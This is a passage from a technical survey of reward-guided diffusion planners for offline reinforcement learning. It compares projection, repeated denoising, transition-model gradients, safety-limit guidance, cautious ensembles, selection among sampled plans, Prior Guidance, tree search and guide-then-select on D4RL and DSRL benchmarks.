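Lee and Choi also tried describing the walls explicitly as a set of spheres, adding a penalty for entering them, and following the penalty's gradient. This reduced the figure for 30 plans only from 66% to 61%. They suggest that such gradients work poorly when the forbidden region has a complicated shape.

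The scores improved on all the benchmarks:

| Tasks | Without LoMAP | With LoMAP |
|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, fixed goal (average of three mazes) | 119.5 | 136.3 |
| Maze2D, random goals (average of three mazes) | 129.4 | 138.9 |
| Locomotion (average of nine datasets) | 77.5 | 82.8 |
| AntMaze, Diffuser (average of four datasets) | 13.3 | 34.2 |
| AntMaze, hierarchical planner (average of four datasets) | 55.3 | 86.7 |

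LoMAP's average gain of 5.3 points on the locomotion tasks is measured from the published Diffuser result. The gain would be 7.5 points if measured from the 75.3 that the restoration gap paper lists for Diffuser. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since Lee and Choi chose among six guidance scales and three numbers of neighbours. About two fifths of the 5.3-point gain comes from one dataset, medium-quality Hopper, where the score rose from 74.3 to 93.7. LoMAP's lead over other ways of repairing plans is small. In the same comparison, restoration gap guidance averages 81.2 and the method that merges many plans into a tree averages 81.3.

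Locomotion tasks do use a return predictor, and LoMAP made their plans more consistent with the real dynamics. Lee and Choi measured the squared distance between each planned state and the state the simulator reached from the previous planned state. The projection reduced this error by 8% to 39% across all nine datasets. They did not report the error of unguided plans, so it is unclear how much of the error the guide caused.

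The gains in AntMaze are much larger. The planner there is hierarchical: one diffusion model generates subgoals 15 timesteps apart, and a second fills in the movements between them. Without the projection, the first model often placed subgoals so that the route between them passed through a wall, and the second model could not fix this.

### What the projection allows and what it blocks

The projection does not correct a guide's errors about plans within the data. In the example of the running robot, suppose the recordings differ only in the robot's speed and the guide scores high speeds too highly. The projection keeps changes in speed, so it does not reduce the guide's push toward higher speeds.

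The projection does not limit how far guidance can push a plan. The directions it keeps form a flat surface that has no edges and extends well past the fastest recording. Choosing new neighbours at each step helps little, because LoMAP compares trajectories by cosine similarity, which ignores their overall size. Doubling every number in a plan leaves its neighbours unchanged. However, LoMAP adds no network of its own, so the planner has no new learned score to exploit.

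The projection can also block good plans that differ from the recordings. Diffuser, trained only on straight paths, could join two of them into a V. If the neighbours are all straight paths travelled at constant speed, every combination of them is also straight, so an exact projection would remove the bend. Lee and Choi acknowledge that staying close to the data may prevent new behaviour, and list tasks that require joining recordings as future work. The projection may also strengthen the preference for familiar routes that Jeon and colleagues noted in diffusion planners.

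A planner can keep its plans close to the data and still produce rare ones. In one maze, Lee and Choi added a gradient that steers towards unusual paths. It uncovered shortcuts that Diffuser had missed, but it also sent some plans through walls. With LoMAP, the planner kept shortcuts and produced feasible paths. Lee and Choi show this only in pictures and don't count the plans.

### Repeating each denoising step

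A milder way to keep plans close to the data is to give the diffusion model more chances to correct each push from the guide. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) steers a robot policy that generates 16 actions at a time. Its guide predicts what the camera will show at the end of the task, and the guide's gradient moves the actions towards outcomes that resemble example images. This gradient is applied during denoising in the same way as a reward gradient, although the guide does not predict return.

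According to Du and Song, Wang and colleagues observed that high guidance scales make action sequences less smooth or even incoherent. A strong gradient moves the noisy actions into regions where the denoising network had little training data. The network then predicts the noise less accurately, and the errors compound over the following steps. Wang and colleagues' remedy is to run each denoising step several times before moving to the next noise level.

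Du and Song normally use four repetitions and scales between 1.2 and 1.8. When the robot had to turn on a switch, success rose with the scale until the actions became unstable. At a scale of 3, more repetitions generally raised the success rate but required more computation. The method can also produce behaviour that is rare in the training data. When Du and Song kept only 1% of the switch recordings in the policy's training data, the guided robot still turned on the switch in 40% of attempts.

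In principle, repetition can also remove the guidance gap. With enough repetitions at one noise level, the samples would settle into the prior's noisy distribution, reweighted by the exponential of the guide at that level. As the noise disappears, the guide's prediction approaches the return of the finished plan. The final samples would then follow the tilted distribution even if the guide was inexact at earlier steps. Four repetitions are unlikely to close the gap fully. Repetition also cannot correct errors in the guide's predictions for finished plans, because better sampling only reproduces those errors more faithfully.

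### Adding the gradient of a transition model

Another way to restrain a plan is to check it against learned dynamics. Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Diffusion Modulation via Environment Mechanism Modeling for Planning*, train a reward model $\hat R$ and a transition model $\hat T$ on the recordings. The transition model is an ensemble of networks, each of which predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state. The planner follows the gradient of

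$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \hat R(s_t, a_t) + \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The second sum is high when each planned state is a likely result of the previous state and action. Its gradient corrects errors from the prior and opposes any reward gradient that would push the plan into violating the dynamics, but it cannot correct a guide that gives a feasible plan too high a score.

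The strength of this correction depends on how confident the transition model is. If a planned position is 0.5 away from the predicted one, the log-probability has a slope of 2 when the predicted standard deviation is 0.5, and a slope of 50 when it is 0.1. The correction from an overconfident transition model can therefore outweigh the reward gradient.

*Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (2025) derives a similar correction by seeking a distribution close to the planner's own whose trajectories are more probable under the dynamics. The solution is again an exponential tilt, but it uses consistency with the dynamics instead of the return.

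Zhang and Guo's planner averaged 87.9 on the nine locomotion datasets, compared with 77.5 for Diffuser and 84.6 for the best hierarchical diffusion planner in their comparison. In the large maze with a fixed goal, it scored 153.2 and Diffuser scored 123.0. But the planner differs from Diffuser in much more than its guide. Its diffusion model is trained with extra weight on high-return recordings, a penalty for breaking the learned dynamics and a bonus for predicted reward. Its locomotion plans are also 100 steps long, while Diffuser's are 32.

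An ablation on six of the locomotion datasets separates some of these changes. The full method averages 100.3 there and Diffuser 88.1.

| Version | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100.3 | |
| Without extra weight on high-return recordings | 99.2 | 1.1 |
| Without the reward bonus in training | 98.6 | 1.6 |
| Without the transition model's gradient in planning | 97.7 | 2.6 |
| Without the dynamics penalty in training | 97.2 | 3.0 |

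The transition gradient helps, but even without it the planner scores almost ten points higher than Diffuser. The reward bonus in training also teaches the prior to produce plans with high predicted rewards. The prior may then already contain the reward model's errors, so it offers less protection against them when the planner follows that model's gradient.

A planner could also exploit the transition model. Recordings of a ball in a maze contain few attempts to pass through a wall, so the model may predict that the ball continues through it and assign a high probability to a plan that crosses the wall. The log-probability also rises as the predicted spread shrinks, which draws plans towards states where the spread is small, even if the predictions there are wrong. Older planners that optimized against a learned dynamics model had the same weakness. Averaging an ensemble should reduce it,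 and so should the diffusion prior. Zhang and Guo report only scores and do not compare the planned transitions with the simulator's, so their results do not show whether exploitation occurred.

### Keeping a safety limit out of the gradient

Adding more gradients can cause new problems. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) describes "manifold rupture", in which a strong safety gradient pushes a plan so far from the data that the robot cannot carry it out, even though the plan satisfies each safety constraint. *Conflict-Aware Additive Guidance for Flow Models under Compositional Rewards* (2026) reports that some guided Maze2D plans missed their endpoint or hit walls. PCGrad, a standard method for reducing conflicts between gradients, could not correct these plans, but the paper's own correction improved the success rate.

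Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave only the return to the gradient. In their setting, each timestep has a cost as well as a reward, for example for touching a hazard, and the total cost $C(\tau)$ must stay within a limit $l$. Their target distribution is

$$p^*(\tau \mid l) \propto p(\tau)\; \mathbb{1}[C(\tau) \leq l]\; \exp(\lambda R(\tau)),$$

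where $R$ is the return and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for plans within the limit and 0 for all others. The indicator has no useful gradient. A network that predicts the cost would have one, but Chen and colleagues found that such predictions had a low and unstable correlation with the true cost.

They use classifier-free guidance for the limit instead. The diffusion model learns to denoise both with and without a stated limit, and the planner exaggerates the difference between its two outputs:

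$$s_{\text{safe}} = s(\tau^i, l) + w\left(s(\tau^i, l) - s(\tau^i)\right).$$

Here $s$ is the model's score and $w$ sets how strongly to apply the limit. The planner then adds the gradient of a return predictor, multiplied by $\lambda$. The user can change the limit during an episode without retraining.

The reward gradient can still undo the limit. In many datasets the plans with the highest returns also have high costs, perhaps because the quickest route passes through a hazard. A small step of size $\eta$ along the reward gradient changes the cost by about $\eta\,\nabla R \cdot \nabla C$, which is positive if reward and cost rise together. Chen and colleagues call this reward-induced cost drift, and it can happen even if the guide predicts every return correctly.

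Part of this drift is another kind of guidance gap. For a noisy trajectory $\tau^i$, the exact guide is $\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(\lambda R) \mid \tau^i, C \leq l]$, which averages only over clean plans that satisfy the limit $C \leq l$. An ordinary return predictor also averages over plans that exceed it.

To reduce the drift, Chen and colleagues change the returns used to train the guide. They subtract a penalty from the return of every recording that has any cost in its first few steps, because the agent executes those steps before it replans. The penalty is large enough to rank every such recording below all the others. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and 32-step plans, it would have to exceed 27.5. Using a first-order approximation and an assumption about the gradients, they prove that this relabelling can lower the cost of guided plans, but not that the plans will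 stay within the limit.

The gradient still depends partly on safety, because the relabelled predictor partly predicts early costs. That predictor may therefore share the weakness that led Chen and colleagues to reject cost predictors.

In tests on the 38 tasks of DSRL, a benchmark for safe offline reinforcement learning, the planner kept its average cost within a stricter limit than usual on 36 tasks. The next best method did so on 27, and TREBI, a diffusion planner guided by a cost classifier, did so on 15. The averages cover 60 episodes per task, so individual episodes may still have exceeded the limit. The planner's caution also reduced its reward, which was slightly below 0 after normalisation on two tasks in which a car has to press buttons.

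Swapping the two roles, so that the gradient handled cost and the conditioning handled reward, pushed the cost over its limit on every task in that comparison. On one driving task, the normalised cost rose from 0.03 to 3.84, against a limit of 1. Without relabelling, stronger reward guidance raised the reward but also took the cost over the limit.

A further test on simulated driving varied both strengths in the full method. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost:

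| Reward guidance | Limit strength $w = 1$ | $w = 2$ | $w = 4$ | $w = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 0.39, 0.14 | 0.40, 0.13 | 0.41, 0.11 | 0.41, 0.11 |
| Second | 0.42, 0.39 | 0.42, 0.36 | 0.43, 0.30 | 0.43, 0.16 |
| Third | 0.49, 0.78 | 0.44, 0.59 | 0.42, 0.41 | 0.35, 0.18 |
| Strongest | 0.51, 1.84 | 0.46, 0.87 | 0.45, 0.52 | 0.31, 0.21 |

Stronger reward guidance raised the cost in every column. With $w = 1$, it increased the reward by about 30% and the cost thirteenfold. With $w = 8$, the cost stayed low, but the reward eventually fell below its starting value, perhaps because two strong pushes together take the plan into regions where the diffusion model is unreliable.

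The planner does not search for plans that a separate cost network rates as safe, so it cannot exploit that network's errors. But the diffusion model can still be wrong about which plans respect the limit, and the reward gradient may steer the planner toward those errors.

### Cautious return predictors

Correcting guide errors requires changing the guide itself. One option is to train several return predictors $J_1, \dots, J_K$ and treat their disagreement as a warning:

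$$J_{\text{cautious}}(\tau) = \operatorname{mean}_k J_k(\tau) - \kappa\, \operatorname{std}_k J_k(\tau).$$

The number $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. *Entropy-regularized Diffusion Policy with Q-Ensembles for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a diffusion policy that generates actions, using the mean minus the standard deviation of several critics. Each critic learns from its own targets. *Diffusion World Model* (2024) penalizes uncertain rewards along trajectories from a diffusion model and trains a value function on the result. It estimates the uncertainty without an ensemble of diffusion models, which would take too much computation to train. An ensemble of return predictors should take less computation, since each predictor is smaller than the diffusion model and only one diffusion model is needed.

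Neither method steers a trajectory planner with its cautious estimate. *RS-Diffuser* steers whole trajectories with a cautious objective, and users can adjust how cautious it is without retraining. But this caution guards against unlucky outcomes, not errors in the value model. If the model has learned the wrong distribution of returns, a low quantile of that distribution can also be wrong.

The running robot example shows the limits of an ensemble. Suppose several linear guides have slopes that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For positive speeds, the cautious guide with $\kappa = 1$ has a slope of 0.95. At a guidance scale of 4, using the cautious guide raises the average true return only from −0.25 to about −0.06, while halving the scale would raise it to 0.75. The guides all overestimate the return of fast plans for the same reason, so their predictions for these plans barely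 differ. Matching the effect of halving the scale would require a $\kappa$ of about 10.

A CQL-style critic would suit this case better because it lowers its estimates for behaviour missing from the data, whether or not other critics' estimates differ. But it could also lead the planner to reject good plans just because they are rare.

An ensemble should do better against errors that differ between guides, such as the ripples in the earlier example. If ten guides have unrelated ripples, averaging the guides partly cancels them. Moving every number to the nearest crest of the average ripple then gains only about 6.5, compared with 23 for a single guide.

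But the disagreement penalty does not remove the remaining overestimate. The planner has set each of the plan's 2,304 numbers so that the ten guides overestimate its value on average. These errors add up to about 6.5 for each guide, with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 across guides. The guides' totals are wrong by similar amounts because the planner has optimized against all of them.

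## Choosing among sampled plans without a reward gradient

A planner that follows a guide's gradient can adjust every number in a plan to exploit the guide's errors, even when the guide averages ten networks. One way to prevent this is to select among samples without using a gradient. The planner draws $N$ plans from the trajectory prior, scores each finished plan with a critic, and executes the one with the highest score. Some guided planners combine this ranking with gradient guidance, but here the ranking is the only use of the reward.

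Selection avoids several earlier difficulties. The critic scores only finished plans, so it doesn't have to handle noisy ones, and there is no guidance gap. The score doesn't need a useful gradient, and its scale doesn't matter. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, but it would make gradient guidance ten times stronger.

Without the gradient, the planner still optimizes for reward by choosing the plan with the highest score, and a plan can win because the critic overestimates it. But the planner can only choose among plans that the prior has produced. In the earlier example of a predictor with a fine ripple in each of a plan's 2,304 numbers, a gradient could raise the predicted return to about 23 above the true return. If the planner instead chose among 50 unguided plans with the same true return, the winner's overestimate would average only about 0.76.

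### How far selection moves from the prior

Let $u(\tau)$ be the probability that a plan drawn from the prior scores lower than plan $\tau$. If $\tau$ is one of the $N$ candidates, it wins when the other $N-1$ all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ draws could be the winner, so without ties the executed plans follow

$$q_N(\tau) = N\, u(\tau)^{N-1}\, p(\tau).$$

The KL divergence from the prior is the average of $\log(N u^{N-1})$ over winning plans. Among winners, $u$ has the density $N u^{N-1}$ between 0 and 1, so $\log u$ averages $-1/N$. This gives

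$$\mathrm{KL}(q_N \,\|\, p) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

If several plans can have the same score, the formula is an upper bound. It equals 1.40 for $N = 10$ and 2.93 for $N = 50$.

The example of the running robot shows what this does to the return. Its guide overestimates the return of very fast plans, and the planner now uses it only for ranking:

| Candidates $N$ | Divergence from the prior | Predicted return | True return |
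|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| 500 | 5.22 | 2.79 | 0.70 |
| 5,000 | 7.52 | 3.43 | 0.27 |

The true return rises and then falls, as it did with a gradient, but it falls slowly. At the same divergence as choosing the best of 50 plans, steering with the gradient would give a true return of only 0.71, because steered plans vary more in speed and more of them are much too fast.

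*Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows the same pattern in plans for the large maze. The planner often misses the high-value routes when it samples one candidate, but with 500 or 5,000 it tends to pick routes that are unlike the training data and that the critic scores too highly.

The formula for $q_N$ also shows that selection never makes a plan more than $N$ times as likely as under the prior. This cap protects against rare errors better than the divergence suggests. In the earlier example, the guide overestimated the return of one plan in a million by 5. Exact steering at a scale of 2 raised the share of these plans to 2.2%, although the divergence from the prior was only 0.19. Choosing the best of 50 raises their share to at most 0.005%.

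The quality of the learned prior limits this protection. In the maze problem that Feng and colleagues examined, about 8% of unguided plans contained impossible moves, so a set of 50 candidates has a 98% chance of including at least one such plan, which the critic has to rank below the feasible ones. The bound also covers only a single decision. A planner that replans at every step selects again each time, so the divergences can add up over an episode.

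### A comparison of sampling methods

Lu and colleagues ran the most extensive test of selection in their 2025 study of planner designs. They compared four ways of producing a plan on nine D4RL tasks: two with a robot arm in a kitchen, four in AntMaze and three in Maze2D. They then repeated the comparison on eight Adroit tasks, in which a simulated hand opens doors, hammers nails, turns a pen or moves a ball.

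The first method selected one plan from a set of samples, normally 50. The second used gradient guidance with a learned return predictor, as in Diffuser. Lu and colleagues tuned the guidance scale for each task between 0.001 and 10, so a badly chosen scale is unlikely to explain a poor result.

The third method was return-conditioned sampling. The diffusion model trains on trajectories paired with their returns, and the planner then samples a plan conditioned on a high return. The planner strengthens this conditioning with classifier-free guidance, which Chen and colleagues used for a cost limit. Lu and colleagues tuned both the guidance strength and the target return. The fourth method executed a single unguided plan.

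Return-conditioned sampling became popular through Decision Diffuser, which Ajay, Du and colleagues introduced in 2022. They argued against steering with a separate value function because learning one brings back the unstable training of conventional offline reinforcement learning, which fits value estimates to other estimates. A diffusion model conditioned on returns needs only supervised training. In the published scores that Lu and colleagues collected, Decision Diffuser scored higher than Diffuser in locomotion (81.8 to 77.5) but lower in AntMaze (3.0 to 13.3).

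Lu and colleagues also varied the planning stride, the number of environment steps between one planned state and the next. The table gives each method's average at its best stride for the first three groups of tasks, and at a stride of 2 for Adroit:

| Method | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D | Adroit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among samples | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 | 69.5 |
| Return-conditioned sampling | 88.6 | 57.1 | 93.5 | 67.7 |
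| Gradient guidance | 62.3 | 71.3 | 127.3 | 62.0 |
| One unguided plan | 64.5 | 68.3 | 58.8 | 60.9 |

Selecting among sampled plans did best in every environment except the kitchen. Gradient guidance more than doubled the unguided score in Maze2D but made little difference elsewhere. Return-conditioned sampling was erratic, scoring 15.1, 29.6, 174.6 and 42.0 in the large maze at strides of 1, 5, 15 and 25. Lu and colleagues suggest that a fixed target return causes problems because the return an agent can still earn changes during an episode. Conditioning on the highest return in the data could also produce unrealistic plans.

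They attribute selection's success to the quality of the data. The Maze2D and AntMaze recordings contain many optimal or nearly optimal trajectories, so a sample of 50 plans is likely to include a good one. Conditioning on a high return did better on the kitchen data, where most of the recordings are mediocre. They hypothesize that selection can beat guidance when a substantial part of the data comes from experts.

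The Adroit results are a rough test of this hypothesis. Selection averaged 115.4 and return-conditioned sampling 111.7 on the four datasets recorded from an expert. The averages were 23.6 and 23.8 on the four that mix human demonstrations with an imitation of them. This fits the hypothesis, but selection's lead on the expert data comes almost entirely from the hammering task. Data quality also doesn't explain why gradient guidance did so badly on the kitchen tasks, where selection beat it by more than 21 points.

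Part of the gap may come from the design of the comparison. The planners that used selection ranked 50 candidate plans per decision, but the tables include no gradient-guided planner that did the same. Lu and colleagues also started from the best overall planner they found, which used selection, and then changed one component at a time, so the network and other settings may suit selection better.

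Other experiments favour the gradient. In Huang and colleagues' tests on a simulated walking robot, one guided plan beat the best of ten unguided plans on four of six aims. In Lu, Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests on single actions, the contrastive guide beat choosing the best of 50 unguided actions in both locomotion and AntMaze. Compared with selection among whole plans, the contrastive guide's published scores are higher in locomotion (86.6 to 83.5) but lower on the four AntMaze datasets of the 2025 comparison (74.7 to 83.2). The 2025 comparison is therefore good evidence against the usual learned return gradient on these tasks, but weaker evidence against gradients in general.

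### Learning where to start denoising

Selecting among sampled plans uses most of its computation on plans that the agent never executes. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proposes Prior Guidance, which aims to produce one good plan directly. It changes the random numbers from which denoising starts and leaves the diffusion model as it is.

This works with a deterministic sampler, which always turns the same starting noise $x_T$ into the same plan $g(x_T)$. The noise normally comes from a standard Gaussian $p$. Prior Guidance instead trains a small network that takes the current state and outputs the mean and spread of a new Gaussian, $p_\psi$. Training looks for a distribution that maximizes

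$$\mathbb{E}_{x_T \sim p_\psi}\left[V(g(x_T))\right] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\psi),$$

where $V$ is the critic and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for moving away from the original noise.

A diffusion model doesn't supply the probability of a finished plan, which makes it hard to penalize unusual plans directly. But if every noise array leads to a different plan, the divergence between two distributions of plans equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of noise. When the noise distributions are Gaussian, this divergence has a simple formula. For example, moving the mean of one noise number from 0 to $m$ adds $m^2/2$ to the penalty. Real samplers take too few steps for the correspondence to be exact, so the penalty on plans is approximate.

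The method trains a second critic that predicts $V(g(x_T))$ from the noise alone, to avoid differentiating through the whole denoising process. This lowers performance only slightly. The average scores for four groups of tasks sum to 413.9 with the second critic and 415.0 with full differentiation.

Prior Guidance follows a reward gradient throughout training, though not when it plans, so it could exploit errors in either critic. Training keeps refitting the second critic to noise from the current distribution, which should correct that critic's errors as the distribution moves towards them. This refitting does not correct the original critic, so only the penalty limits exploitation of its errors.

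The scores depend on which version of selection serves as the baseline. The middle column below comes from a faster re-implementation of the planner of Lu and colleagues, on which Prior Guidance is built, and the last column gives their original results:

| Tasks | Prior Guidance | Selection, re-implemented | Selection, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 84.6 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Kitchen | 81.3 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
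| AntMaze | 83.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| Maze2D | 164.6 | 158.5 | 163.6 |

Prior Guidance outperforms the re-implementation, which uses the same diffusion model and critic, in every group. It performs about as well as the original in three groups and worse in the kitchen group. It also needs a suitable $\lambda$, and the experiments covered six values between 0.001 and 50. Its clearest advantage is that it matches selection among sampled plans while generating only one plan per decision.

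A single Gaussian may not cover several good routes at once. Replacing it with a mixture of Gaussians raised the AntMaze average from 83.4 to 85.8 but lowered the locomotion average from 84.6 to 82.4.

### Searching over branches

The planner of Jeon and colleagues is meant for rewards that arrive only when the agent has to act, such as a piece of gold placed off the usual route through a maze. It builds a tree of plans in three stages:

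1. It generates a batch of "parent" plans and pushes them apart, so that they differ more than ordinary samples would. This push applies to the parts of the state that the reward ignores, such as a robot's joint angles. The parts that the reward does score, such as the positions of blocks, can follow the reward gradient.
2. It picks a random point in each parent plan and keeps everything before it. It adds some noise to the plan and denoises it again with the reward gradient, producing a "child" with the same beginning.
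3. It scores all the parents and children and executes the best.

This therefore combines selection and steering, and each stage can use a different version of the reward. For gold collection, the gradient lowers the summed distance from all planned positions to the gold, which pulls the whole route towards it even though one visit is enough. The final ranking uses only the smallest distance, which is much closer to the aim.

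In maze tasks with one hidden piece of gold, the full method averaged 43.7, while generating the same total number of plans and choosing the best averaged 21.1. The full method's score fell to 24.7 without child plans, which refine the parent plans, and to 40.1 without the push that separates the parents, so most of the gain comes from refinement.

A robot-arm task gave a similar result. Its reward has a wide peak at a mediocre location for the blocks and a narrow, higher peak elsewhere. The full method scored 66.8, compared with 35.7 for choosing the best plan, and removing the push between parents hardly changed its score. In an AntMaze task with several goals, the full method's advantage was smaller (66.1 to 61.3), and it did almost as well without children.

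Jeon and colleagues group their selection baseline with the guided methods, so these figures do not show how the tree compares with selection among unguided plans. The rewards are also distance-based formulas, which leave little room for critic error. The results support searching more widely and then refining, but they don't test whether a tree search exploits errors in a learned return predictor.

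### Guiding first, then selecting

In *Diffusion-DICE*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024) steer a few candidates and then choose among them, a procedure they call guide-then-select. The candidates are single actions, not whole trajectories. They argue that both the contrastive guide and ordinary selection rely on the critic's values for diffusion-generated actions. Some of these actions are unlike anything in the data, and the critic tends to overestimate their value. Drawing more candidates produces more such actions.

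Their guide therefore trains only on recorded actions. Each recorded action $a$ in state $s$ gets a weight $w(s,a)$, which is high if an improved policy that stays close to the data would take the action more often. The guide $g$ receives a noisy copy of the action, and training minimizes the average of

$$w\, e^{-g} + g.$$

For a given noisy action, setting the derivative to zero gives $1 - \mathbb{E}[w]\,e^{-g} = 0$, so the best value is $g = \log \mathbb{E}[w]$. This has the same form as the exact guide derived earlier, with $w$ in place of the exponential of the return. Unlike contrastive training, this method needs only one recorded action per state.

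The weight is $e^A$ when the advantage $A = Q - V$ is negative and $1 + A/2$ when it is positive. Mao and colleagues chose this form for numerical stability, but it also limits the effect of overestimates. In the earlier example of an ordinary action with a mistaken advantage of 7, the weight is 4.5 instead of about 1,100.

*Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects Mao and colleagues' account of the weight. They described it as the ratio of how often two policies visit each state and action, but their training procedure learns only how to correct the choice of action within a state. The guidance is still valid because it needs only that correction.

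Mao and colleagues illustrate the argument with a two-dimensional problem in which all recorded actions lie in a ring. The true reward is highest at the outer edge, but the learned reward is wrongly high in the empty centre, where the diffusion model occasionally generates an action. A contrastive guide pulled actions into the centre, and selecting from many unguided actions also picked overrated ones. Guide-then-select found the outer edge. Mao and colleagues built the example to show this failure, so it doesn't indicate how common it is.

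A second test is more informative because it compares predicted values with actual returns. Mao and colleagues ran the method for ten episodes with and without its guide, using the same critic and diffusion model. With the guide, the chosen actions had lower predicted values but earned higher returns. The critic therefore overestimated actions more when they were chosen without the guide.

On D4RL, the method had the best score on 13 of 15 locomotion and AntMaze tasks. It averaged 90.6 on locomotion and 83.0 on AntMaze, compared with 82.1 and 79.2 for IDQL, which selects samples without guiding them, and 86.6 and 78.3 for the contrastive guide. The methods train their critics differently, so the improvement may not come entirely from guide-then-select.

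It is unclear how much of this carries over to trajectory planners. Diffuser's guide already trains only on recorded trajectories and their returns, and its predictions can still be wrong for steered plans. Training on recorded data keeps the critic's errors on generated actions out of the guide, but the sampler can still produce samples for which the guide is unreliable. The final selection also still scores generated actions, though fewer of them.

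### Choosing a method

The main drawback of selection is the computation it requires. With 50 candidates and 20 denoising steps, each decision takes 1,000 evaluations of the diffusion network, while gradient guidance takes 20 evaluations and 20 gradients of the guide. Parallel hardware can process the candidates together, which reduces the delay but not the amount of work. Prior Guidance also needs only one denoising run, but it requires more training. The tree search needs far more computation. In the maze tasks with gold, it generated 256 plans with 256 denoising steps each, or about 65,000 evaluations.

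The cap that protects selection from rare errors also makes it more likely to miss rare good plans. If 5% of the prior's plans are excellent, 50 candidates have a 92% chance of including at least one. The chance falls to 39% if 1% are excellent, and to 5% if 0.1% are. A gradient, or a shifted noise distribution, can make such plans common if the critic scores them highly. Selection is therefore a better choice when good behaviour is already common in the recordings, as Lu and colleagues suggest.

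When a new reward is given as a formula, selection can use it immediately, even if it has no useful gradient. The tree search can too, but it steers with a smooth substitute for the reward. Prior Guidance must retrain its noise distribution and second critic for each new reward, while guide-then-select needs a new critic and a new guide. Return-conditioned sampling is the least flexible, because its diffusion model was trained on the old returns.

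Selection limits the damage from a bad critic, but its results still depend on the critic. In Lu and colleagues' AntMaze experiments with a stride of 5, executing the plan the critic ranked highest gave an average score of 29.6, while executing a single unguided plan gave 41.4. Selection was worse on three of the four datasets. A critic that ranked the plans even slightly better than chance should not have lowered the score, so this one probably ranked bad plans above good ones, although Lu and colleagues do not discuss the result. At a stride of 25, selection raised the average from 68.3 to 83.2.
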